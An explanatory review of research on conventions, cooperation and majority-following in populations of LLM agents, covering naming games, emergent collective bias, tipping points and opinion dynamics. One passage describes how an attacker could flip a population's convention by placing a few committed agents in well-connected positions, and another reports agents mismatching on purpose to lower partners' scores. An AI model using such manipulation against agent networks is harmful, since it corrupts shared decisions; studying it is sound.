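# Cooperation, Consensus and Ethical Judgment in Groups of Language Model Agents

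## What it would mean for agents to cooperate, agree and judge ethically

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, with instructions, a memory and a set of actions it can take, such as sending a message or booking a room. Groups of these agents now negotiate, divide up work and discuss decisions with little human direction. Researchers ask whether these groups can learn to cooperate and agree, and whether ethical judgment can arise among them without anyone specifying it in advance.

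Groups of language model agents can cooperate and agree under some conditions. They can settle arbitrary matters among themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reviews experiments in which whole populations of agents came to share a convention through local exchanges alone. Cooperation is less dependable when an agent has to give something up, and it varies with the model, the wording of the instructions and the rules of the game. Groups can also arrive at moral verdicts and rules that nobody wrote into their instructions, which researchers call emergent. But the models had learned from a great deal of human moral writing before they interacted, so whether these verdicts and rules were already specified depends on whether "specified" covers training as well as instructions. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "a thin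 line between emergence and retrieval", because a norm that appears in a group may have formed there or may come straight from what the model had already learned.

### How a group of agents works

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model combined with a harness, the ordinary computer code that runs it. The harness writes the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it acts, including its role, the rules, its goal and its memory. It then runs the model, carries out whatever action the output names, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The model keeps nothing between runs, so an agent can use information about yesterday's quarrel over a room only if the harness stores a record of it and puts it back in the prompt.

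Suppose that ten teams share an office with too few meeting rooms, and each team has an LLM agent that books rooms for it. The design team's agent receives a prompt containing its role, the calendar, the last few messages and a list of permitted actions. Its model produces the line "I'm taking Room A at ten." The harness makes the booking and copies the line into the prompts of the other agents, whose models then run in turn. Agents converse by repeating this process. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, distinguish central control, where a manager agent would assign the rooms, from decentralised control, where the ten agents would decide among themselves. They also point out that ordinary language is ambiguous in ways that designers of older systems avoided by using formal message languages. For example, "I'm taking Room A" could be a request or a report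 of something already done.

The ten agents may run on ten different models or on one. If they run on one, they have the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) and differ only in their prompts. Ten matching votes from agents that share a model are weaker evidence than ten matching votes from people who grew up apart.

A language model agent can refuse a request tactfully or give an opinion on queue-jumping before it has any contact with other agents, because of what it learned in training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict human text, now almost the entire internet, which contains many examples of people queuing, haggling, apologising for double bookings and arguing about what is fair. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. Often people rate its answers, and developers use the ratings to adjust the weights so that highly rated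 kinds of answer become more likely.

Older simulations of artificial societies did not have this complication because their agents followed hand-coded rules and had no comparable background knowledge of the world. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in 1986 that norms could emerge among self-interested agents of that kind, the norms had to come from the rules and the interaction. Norms among LLM agents could also come from the agents' background knowledge.

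### Coordination, consensus and convention

Coordination means matching others' choices when everyone gains from a match. Two of the booking agents must choose a room for a joint meeting, and Room A and Room B are equally good. Each agent gains 1 if both pick the same room and 0 if not. The payoffs favour neither room, so the agents cannot settle on one by reasoning about them, and if they chose at random they would meet only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the same problem with two diners and two restaurants.

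Past experience can break a tie between options with equal payoffs, and so can salience, the tendency of one option to stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name a time and place to meet a friend in New York without consulting the friend, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Agents that run on the same model have learned from the same text, so the same option may well stand out to all of them.

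Consensus is a state in which every member of a group holds the same choice or opinion, regardless of how the group got there. If all ten agents name Room A on the first morning, before exchanging any messages, they have a consensus without having interacted.

A convention is an arbitrary shared practice that each member follows because the others do. The definition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis set several conditions for a regularity of behaviour to count as a convention in a recurring situation:

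- Everyone conforms to it, and everyone expects everyone else to.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform.
- There is an incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer in the same way if at least all but one followed that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The practice of holding joint meetings in Room A can meet these conditions. Room B would have served as well, but an agent that goes there alone misses the meeting, so the practice sustains itself. Such a practice can arise without explicit agreement. David Hume, whose analysis Lewis developed, gave the example of two men who fall into rhythm rowing a boat.

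Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of the definition. Some object that real conventions survive a good deal of non-conformity, others that common knowledge is too strong a requirement. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as members of an isolated society might with their only language. Looser readings are more practical for work on agents, because an experimenter can check whether Room A persists, and whether Room B would have persisted had the group started there, but cannot check endless levels of what agents know about each other's knowledge.

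In another revision directly relevant to language models, Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends in part on how likely a given solution was to emerge. If a hundred separate groups of agents split evenly between the rooms, the practice in each is highly arbitrary. If ninety-five choose Room A, the practice is less arbitrary, because the choice mostly reflects a tendency the agents already had, perhaps to favor the letter that comes first in the alphabet.

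### Cooperation and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation means acting for mutual benefit, even when an individual could gain by not doing so. This differs from coordination, where no one gains by deviating alone. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess.

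The booking agents can face the same choice. Each can book only the room its team needs, or also hold a spare in case a meeting overruns. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other agent.

| | Other books only what it needs | Other also holds a spare |
|---|---|---|
| **Books only what it needs** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Also holds a spare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

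An agent that holds a spare gets 3 instead of 2 if the other agent shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also holds a spare. Holding a spare is better either way, so two agents that each maximise their own payoff get 1 apiece when they could have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the general form as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to defect alone (here 3), *R* is the reward for joint cooperation (2), *P* is the punishment for joint defection (1) and *S* is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

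The tragedy of the commons is a version of the problem for larger groups. Suppose the calendar stays usable only if more than a threshold number of agents each give up a spare room. A usable calendar is worth *b* to each agent, and a spare room is worth a smaller amount *c*. If enough agents contribute, each contributor gets *b* − *c*, while an agent that keeps its spare room gets *b*. Each agent therefore does better by keeping its room, unless its own contribution is the one that takes the group past the threshold.

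Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs in the table, an agent that holds a spare once against such a partner and then returns to restraint gets 3 and then 0, instead of the 2 and 2 it would have got from restraint in both rounds. The threat of retaliation works only while another round is likely, since nobody can punish a defection in the last one. A single mistake can also set two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn. The economist Robert Sugden described a more forgiving variant, in which a player punishes a defection for a fixed number of rounds before cooperating again, and accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. Sugden counts this pattern as a convention, but it does not meet Lewis's definition because it does not solve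 a coordination problem.

### Social norms and ethical judgment

A social norm is a shared rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and believe they ought to follow. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow norms because of a conditional preference. They prefer to conform if they believe both that enough others follow the rule, which she calls an empirical expectation, and that enough others think people should follow it, a normative expectation.

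An agent that ignores the Room A convention ends up alone, whereas one that ignores a norm of releasing unneeded rooms benefits, and the others have grounds to object. Bicchieri claims that a norm, where it exists, turns a social dilemma into a coordination game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) shows joint cooperation rising from second-best to best for both players, while defecting against a cooperator falls from best to third. Joint defection remains a stable outcome, so each player still needs reason to think that the other will follow the norm. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to reproach those who upset a practice that everyone relies on. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, and that a group could keep a convention without anyone regarding it as binding.

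Bicchieri argues that moral rules differ from social norms because conformity to a norm depends on what others do or expect, whereas a moral commitment need not. In one thought experiment, she asks whether a habitually truthful person would stay truthful on finding that people systematically lie. Researchers could test an agent similarly by altering the messages it receives so that every other agent appears to hoard rooms, then checking whether it still refrains from hoarding.

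The words "expect" and "prefer" need care when applied to LLM agents. Bădică and colleagues think it relatively clear that LLMs have no beliefs or desires in the human sense, though the vocabulary remains useful for structuring agents. Bicchieri's account is compatible with a more modest reading, in which beliefs and preferences are dispositions to act in certain circumstances. A researcher can vary what an agent has seen, ask it to predict the others' choices and record what it does, without deciding whether it believes anything.

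An ethical judgment is a verdict on what someone ought to do or may do. For example, an agent might decide whether a team with an emergency may take a room that another team booked first. Such a verdict can conflict with the group's norms. Bicchieri observes that many norms are not socially beneficial, and ten agents could firmly uphold a rule that interns' meetings always yield to other meetings. An agent can also act against its own judgment, for instance by hoarding after it has called hoarding unfair.

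### Three senses of "learn"

In in-context learning, an agent adapts within a conversation because its prompt changes, while its weights stay the same. An agent whose prompt includes the line "Room C is closed" will usually avoid Room C, while another agent on the same model without that line will not. Fictitious play is a simple game-theoretic model of comparable learning in people, in which a player counts how often others have made each choice and picks the best reply. For example, a player who wants to be in the same room as the others and remembers only the last ten rounds will go to Room A if they chose it in seven of those rounds.

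Strategies can also pass from one generation of agents to the next. A researcher might copy the written strategies of the highest-scoring agents into the prompts of their successors. The group then changes even if no single agent does. In the simplest formal treatment, replicator dynamics, the share *x* of agents using a strategy changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is that strategy's average payoff and *f̄* is the population's average. Selection by score can spread selfishness as easily as cooperation. In the one-round game in the table, for example, if half the agents hold spares, they average 2 while the restrained agents average 1, so hoarding spreads.

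Training changes a model's weights, so its effects outlast the conversation. In reinforcement learning, actions followed by higher reward become more likely. A good way to test whether a habit is in the weights is to erase the agents' memories and prompts and see whether the habit remains.

### What someone can specify in advance

Four things, all fixed before the agents interact, can determine how a group behaves. The instructions may specify the result ("share the rooms fairly"). The payoff may reward it, as when agents earn points for every room they release. The rules of interaction fix who can message whom, how many rounds there are, how much each agent remembers and whether it votes in public. The model's training also gives it values.

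"On their own" can mean free of any one of these, and a group free of one may still be bound by another. For example, agents that nobody told to share may still be earning points for sharing. The rules of interaction are easy to overlook, but they can change the outcome considerably. Suppose two teams sit on different floors, and a joint meeting is worth 2 to the team whose floor hosts it, 1 to the other, and nothing to either if they go to different floors. If each team's agent picks a floor at random, independently of the other, the fair equilibrium gives each an average of 2/3. If both agents see the same coin toss and follow it, each averages 3/2. A designer who adds the coin therefore more than doubles the average payoff without changing anyone's instructions or values.

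Experimenters can vary the instructions, payoffs and rules, and compare models with different training. But they cannot run an LLM agent with no training, so people still argue over whether agents' ethics are their own.

### What each kind of study can show

Coordination experiments show agreement most clearly because the options are equally good, so agents have no reason to choose one on merit. These experiments, like those on how opinions spread, need a control in which each agent chooses alone, to reveal any preference it already had. Task experiments measure whether agents can work together when told to, which depends more on competence than on willingness. Economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma give agents a selfish reason not to cooperate. But these games are so well known that a model may be reproducing a textbook answer; more than a thousand articles on the Prisoner's Dilemma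 appeared in the 1960s and 1970s alone. Training experiments can establish that selection or reward produces cooperation that was absent at the start.

The most direct way to study ethical judgment in groups is to have agents judge a moral dilemma alone and then again in discussion. The difference between the two verdicts measures the effect of the group. In simulated societies, agents interact at length, and researchers can see rules form and agents enforce them. Small variations can change the course of a whole simulation, as van Duijn and colleagues note, so a single run proves little. Researchers who observe agents at work outside the laboratory see real tasks with real consequences, but they control almost nothing and often cannot tell how much a human owner steered the agents.

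## Naming games: how a population settles on a shared convention

The naming game is a coordination game played by a population whose members meet only in pairs. It tests whether a convention like the Room A habit can spread through a group when no member can see the whole group or has any reason to unite it. Luc Steels devised the game in 1995 for artificial agents. Twenty years later, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli found that people playing it also settle on a shared name, as long as any player can be paired with any other.

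### The rules

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with LLM agents. In each encounter, the program picks two agents at random. Each agent chooses from a list of permitted names, usually single letters, without seeing the other's choice. The program reshuffles the list for every choice so that no name benefits from its position. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. The program then adds the encounter to each agent's memory, which starts empty and holds that agent's last five encounters.

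The prompt gives each player the goal of maximising its own points. If a partner will choose some name with probability *p*, then choosing that name earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average. With ten names and no history, *p* is about 0.1, so the player loses 35 points on average. A player does best by choosing the name its next partner is most likely to choose, and its only evidence about that is the five encounters it remembers.

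The prompt never mentions a population. It describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, so an agent that keeps meeting new partners has no way of knowing it except from their choices. Nobody earns points for group-wide agreement, and no agent sees how many others use a name. (Agents that can see the whole group's choices may simply follow the majority, which is a different process.)

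### Reaching consensus

The experiment used four models from 2023 and 2024: Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten names to choose from. Several names were about equally popular at first, then one quickly displaced the rest. Populations on three of the models had a shared name by about round 15, while those on Llama 2 took longer. If a round has as many encounters as there are agents, as in the same research group's later work, 15 rounds is 360 encounters, or about 30 per agent.

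In further tests with Llama 3, Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations of up to 200 agents reached consensus in about as many rounds as smaller ones, although by then each agent could have met only a fraction of the others. Agents choosing from all 26 letters of the alphabet also reached consensus.

Agreement is harder to reach when agents meet only a few neighbours. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each agent had three fixed partners and chose from ten letters. Within about 200 encounters, most of the 432 runs had narrowed to three letters or fewer, but only a minority had settled on one. In the more clustered networks, partners ended up matching about nine times in ten, while different neighbourhoods kept different letters. Longer memories also hindered agreement.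 In the less clustered networks, the final rate of matches fell from 99.6% when agents remembered two encounters to 85.2% when they remembered ten, probably because old, conflicting encounters still influenced their choices.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that fictitious play, in which an agent makes the best reply to its partners' recent choices, predicted the agents' decisions better than a rule of repeating whatever had succeeded. The result seems to hold for models other than Gemini. Given 240 of the same histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o mini did so in 94.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, is the newest model in any of these naming-game studies, and it made only these isolated choices. Nobody has yet published a full naming game with the leading models of 2026.

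Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can also affect how quickly a group agrees. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, varied it in a different version of the game, where one agent proposes a word and the other agent's model answers yes or no to adding the word to that agent's list. If the answer is yes, both agents discard all their other words. In groups of 150, a higher temperature slowed agreement with Llama 3.1 8B, made little difference with Mistral 7B and sped it up with Phi-3 14B. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 groups still had about seven words in use after 90,000 steps.

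### How unbiased agents produce a biased group

Over many runs, some letters become the convention far more often than others, even though any letter would serve equally well. This is partly because individual agents favor some letters before they have any history. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred A at the outset, and every population settled on A.

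But a population can also favour a name that its members do not favour when tested alone, which researchers call collective bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested for this by limiting agents to two letters, Q and M. Agents with empty memories showed no significant preference on any of the four models. Yet Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 populations settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36 of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations settled on M in 26 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve, so the evidence of a bias in Claude is weak for this pair.

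Llama 3.1 agents' choices in their first three encounters show where the bias comes from. In the first, an agent chooses M with probability 0.508, which is indistinguishable from an even split over 10,000 trials.

At the second encounter, an agent remembers one of four things, all about equally likely:

- It chose Q and its partner chose M. It now chooses M with probability 0.951.
- It chose M and its partner chose Q. It now chooses M with probability 0.005.
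- Both chose Q. It now chooses M with probability 0.003.
- Both chose M. It now chooses M with probability 0.990.

The agent almost always repeats a name that matched and switches to its partner's name after a mismatch. It does this nearly equally for both letters, and the four probabilities average 0.487, which is still consistent with no preference.

By the third encounter, the average rises to 0.563, which chance cannot explain. The table below pairs the eight most likely memories so that the two in each pair differ only in having Q and M swapped. Each encounter lists the agent's own choice first. If the agent treated the two letters the same, the two probabilities in each row would add up to 1.

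| Memory | Chance of M next | Memory with letters swapped | Chance of M next | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q–M, then M–Q | 0.549 | M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, then M–Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 0.011 | 1.010 |
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |

Almost four-fifths of the tilt towards M comes from the top row, where the agent has failed twice and each letter appears twice in its memory. The agent tends to break this tie in favour of M. A test with an empty memory cannot detect this tendency, because it appears only after certain histories.

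In a population, the small bias towards M grows. After a few encounters, agents choose M slightly more often, so others meet it more often. Those that had chosen Q then fail to match their partners and switch, which makes M still more common. The figure of 0.563 probably understates the effect, because in a real run some partners have already had more encounters and favour M more strongly.

Post-training alone does not explain the bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, using two random character strings as names. The probability of choosing the eventual favourite was 0.506 at the first encounter, 0.630 at the second and 0.592 at the third.

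### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

A bias towards M may matter less than a bias between socially loaded words, because letters carry little meaning. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used eleven pairs of such words, including "man" and "woman", in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, published in August in *PNAS*. They tested four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

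Running a model for every choice takes too much computation in a very large population, so the researchers extracted each model's policy in advance. With two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers prompted the model with each memory and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the resulting table and draws a word with the recorded probabilities. Because the prompt doesn't include the group's size, the same table works for two agents or 100,000.

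In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the method with live models. They asked Phi-4, with a memory of three encounters, for 1,000 answers in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states, about as many as chance would produce. In three combinations of model and word pair, live populations also chose each word about as often as simulated ones. These checks used small groups, but extrapolating to large ones is fairly safe here because each agent faces the same decision regardless of group size.

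In populations of 24 agents, group outcomes differed from individual agents' initial preferences in three ways. When choosing between "American" and "Mexican", Llama and GPT-4o agents began with a preference for "Mexican", and interaction amplified it. Between "White" and "African", they began neutral, and interaction created a bias towards "African". Between "straight" and "gay", they began with a preference for "straight", and interaction reversed it. The direction of the group's bias also depended on the model. Populations of QwQ and Phi-4 agents converged on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his", though individual agents on all four models began with nearly the same preferences. In the classical naming game, whose agents follow fixed rules, interaction amplifies a preference but does not create or reverse one.

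Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave each other short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created biases, and these still grew with group size. More testing is needed to tell whether reversals still occur when agents give reasons.

The paper calls these effects "collective misalignment". In AI safety, misalignment usually means a conflict between what a system does and what people want or value. Here it means only that the group's outcome differs from what its members' initial preferences would suggest, and the paper explicitly distinguishes the two senses. For example, a population is misaligned in this sense if its members start out indifferent between M and Q but settle on M, even though no human value is at stake. The paper also does not claim that "gay" is a better or worse outcome than "straight". In practice, a developer who tests agents one at a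 time and finds them neutral cannot assume that a group of them will be neutral too.

### Why large groups become predictable

Larger populations settle on the same word more reliably. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the probability of consensus on "African" was 0.599 with three agents, 0.720 with ten, 0.981 with a hundred and 1.00 with a thousand. Flint and colleagues call the favoured word "strong" and the other "weak". Above some threshold size, every population that reaches consensus settles on the strong word. The threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word a group favours, since Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

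The difference arises because chance has more influence in small groups. In a group of three, a couple of chance matches on "White" can fill most of the agents' memories with that word and settle the convention. In a group of a thousand, chance matches occur in both directions and largely cancel out, so the average bias of the agents' policies determines the outcome.

The researchers describe this limit with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Then

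d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The first term counts the agents leaving state *k*, because each new encounter changes their memory. The second counts the agents entering it, summed over every possible meeting that leads there. The equation is deterministic and every population starts with all memories empty, so every population must follow the same path to the same end.

Full agreement on either word is often stable, meaning that a population would return to it after a small disturbance. Each stable outcome has a basin of attraction, the set of starting conditions from which a population ends up there. A population with empty memories starts in the strong word's basin whatever its size, but if it is small, a run of chance outcomes can move it into the other word's basin.

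Large Llama populations, however, never agreed when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". The strong word can also depend on the network, not only on the model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests the same extracted policies in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs in every kind of network. But in GPT-4o populations of 100,000, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, and "he" always won when each agent had only four neighbours.

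### Overturning a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always make the same choice, whatever the others do. To see how many it takes to overturn a convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues used two letters, M (the strong one) and Q (the weak one). They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then introduced agents that always chose the other. The newcomers had only a limited effect until their number passed a threshold, above which the whole population switched.

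| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from one in 48 to two-thirds of the population, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so their agreement on Q was barely a convention.

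In a comparable experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Theoretical models put the threshold between 10% and 40%. Claude came close to the human figure, but the other models mostly did not. LLM populations therefore have a tipping point, as human ones do, but mostly at a different minority size. The individual percentages are rough, since the Llama 3 figures come from three runs per condition and the others from ten. Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory.

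In later simulations with 10,000 agents who could all meet one another, Passaro and colleagues measured the share of agents needed to overturn the strong word. The median across word pairs was 17% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for QwQ. Overturning the weak word usually took a smaller share, only 0.2% for Llama.

The position of the committed agents can matter as much as their number. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held those positions, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. An attacker could therefore change the convention by placing a few committed agents in well-connected positions, without hacking anything or sending a malicious instruction.

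### What the prompt asks for and what it leaves out

The prompt's reward for matching can explain why a pair of agents agrees, but nobody asked for or rewarded a single name for the whole population, or specified which name it would be. An agent that matches its partner shows only that it can respond to an incentive, and agents did not always do even that. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents sometimes mismatched on purpose to reduce the other player's score, although they lost the same 50 points themselves.

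Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspect that even the global convention may come from training. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the set-up resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many, though fewer, predicted how the game would converge globally. So the agents might be reproducing published findings about such games. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the experiment's code made convergence trivial, because after a match it reduced an agent's options to the matching name.

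Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models given this prompt believe they face one opponent. Every model they asked said so. A model that believes this has no reason to steer a population towards consensus. If agents did rigidly repeat their first successful name, as the textbook advice for two players suggests, different pairs would keep different names and the group would stay divided. They also defend the update rule as a standard part of the game.

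The reply is strongest on the group-level effects. An agent could not learn from a textbook on coordination games that M should beat Q, or that "her" should win on one model and "his" on another. The charge about the code also fails against the later simulations of Flint and colleagues, where agents can produce either word regardless of what they remember and populations still converge. But Barrie and Törnberg may well be right about the individual agent. Repeating a success and copying a partner after a failure is a sensible habit that a model could easily have learned from human text. The agents seem to start with this habit, and random pairing turns it into a convention that none of them aimed at.

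*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises two further difficulties. First, experiments that specify the stakes in the prompt cannot show what stakes, if any, LLMs have of their own. Second, under the paper's definition, a norm must be one of several outcomes that similar groups could actually reach. By that standard, a population above its threshold size does not have a norm, because it would settle on the same word every time.

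Lewis's definition of a convention is easier to satisfy, because it requires only an alternative that everyone would follow if everyone else did. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" appear to meet this condition even when they are large. The stability analysis by Flint and colleagues indicates that a large population already agreed on "White" would keep using it, though it would never settle on "White" if it started with empty memories. Simons, Zollman and O'Connor treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and on their view the same practice is highly arbitrary in a group of three but hardly arbitrary in a group of a thousand.

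## Opinion experiments: when groups follow the majority

In opinion experiments, each agent sees what all the others currently choose, instead of learning about the group one partner at a time as in the naming game. The group can reach agreement simply because its members tend to side with the majority, and researchers can measure how strong that tendency is in a given model. This tendency can do harm when the question has a right answer.

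### The majority force

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; preprint first circulated in 2024), agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Half the group starts with each. The program then picks one agent at random, shows it the current choices of all the others, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt calls the others "your friends" but includes no instruction to agree with them and no reward for doing so. Agents have no memory and are not shown their own current choice, so each decision depends only on what the others are choosing at that moment. Most models are slightly biased toward one letter, so the program swaps the labels at random between steps to cancel the bias.

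The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, where each agent updated its opinion roughly ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach unanimity in the time allowed.

To compare the models, the researchers describe the state of a group by its average opinion, *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*, where *N*₊ agents support the first option, *N*₋ support the second, and *N* is the size of the group. An even split gives *m* = 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that an updating agent picks the first option is then close to

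*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. At *β* = 0 an agent chooses between the two opinions at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. The curve fits nine of the ten models, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned somewhat against small majorities.

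Suppose that 30 of 50 agents currently choose k, so that *m* = 0.2. If *β* is 2, the next agent picks k with probability 0.69. That is higher than the 60% who already choose k, so the majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink.

A model can have a weak majority force even if it can count. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reliably join the majority, but when De Marzo and colleagues asked it for the most frequent letter in a sequence, it was right at least 95% of the time on ordinary sequences. On nearly balanced sequences of 501 letters it scored 80%, slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The wording of the prompt also matters for some models. Two of five phrasings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve.

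### Two thresholds

For any agreement to form, a small majority has to grow. Over one unit of time, in which each agent updates once on average, *m* changes at the rate

d*m*/d*t* = 2*P*(*m*) − 1 − *m* = tanh(*βm*) − *m*.

When *m* is small, tanh(*βm*) is nearly *βm*, so the rate is about (*β* − 1)*m*. If *β* is below 1, any chance majority fades and the group stays near an even split. If *β* is above 1, the majority grows until *m* = tanh(*βm*). Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which atoms align with one another when the temperature is low enough.

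The resting point usually falls short of unanimity. At *β* = 1.5 it is *m* = 0.86, or about 46 agents out of 50. Full consensus needs a stronger majority force, and the required strength depends on the size of the group. In a group that already agrees, an updating agent still picks the other option with probability 1 − *P*(1), which is roughly e^(−2*β*). Among *N* agents, about *N*e^(−2*β*) therefore stray in each unit of time. Setting that number to one gives the second threshold:

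*β* ≈ (ln *N*)/2.

For 50 agents, the threshold is 3.91/2, or about 1.96, at which each agent goes against the majority about once in 50 choices. For 1,000 agents, the threshold is 6.91/2, or about 3.45, and each agent can go against the majority only about once in 1,000 choices.

De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold from random fluctuations. Near consensus, the group's opinion rests about 2e^(−2*β*) below unanimity and typically fluctuates by about √(2/*N*) e^(−*β*). The fluctuations can carry the group to unanimity once they are as large as that gap. Setting the two equal gives *β* = ½ ln(2*N*), but the paper drops the 2, which lowers the threshold by 0.35 at every group size. The time a group needs to agree grows only logarithmically with its size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never become unanimous.

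### How large a group can agree

For most models, the majority force weakens as the list of other agents gets longer, while the force needed for consensus rises. A model's critical group size is the size at which the two forces are equal.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.45 |
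| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | – |

In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 70B agents had repeated chances to agree, and any group that failed split according to its members' choices. The resulting groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree. Naming-game populations become more predictable as they grow, but their prompts don't get longer with group size, as the prompts in this demonstration do.

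The 2026 *Science Advances* version of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's paper, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, adds "majority-following" to the title. Its results still come from ten Claude, GPT and Llama models, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

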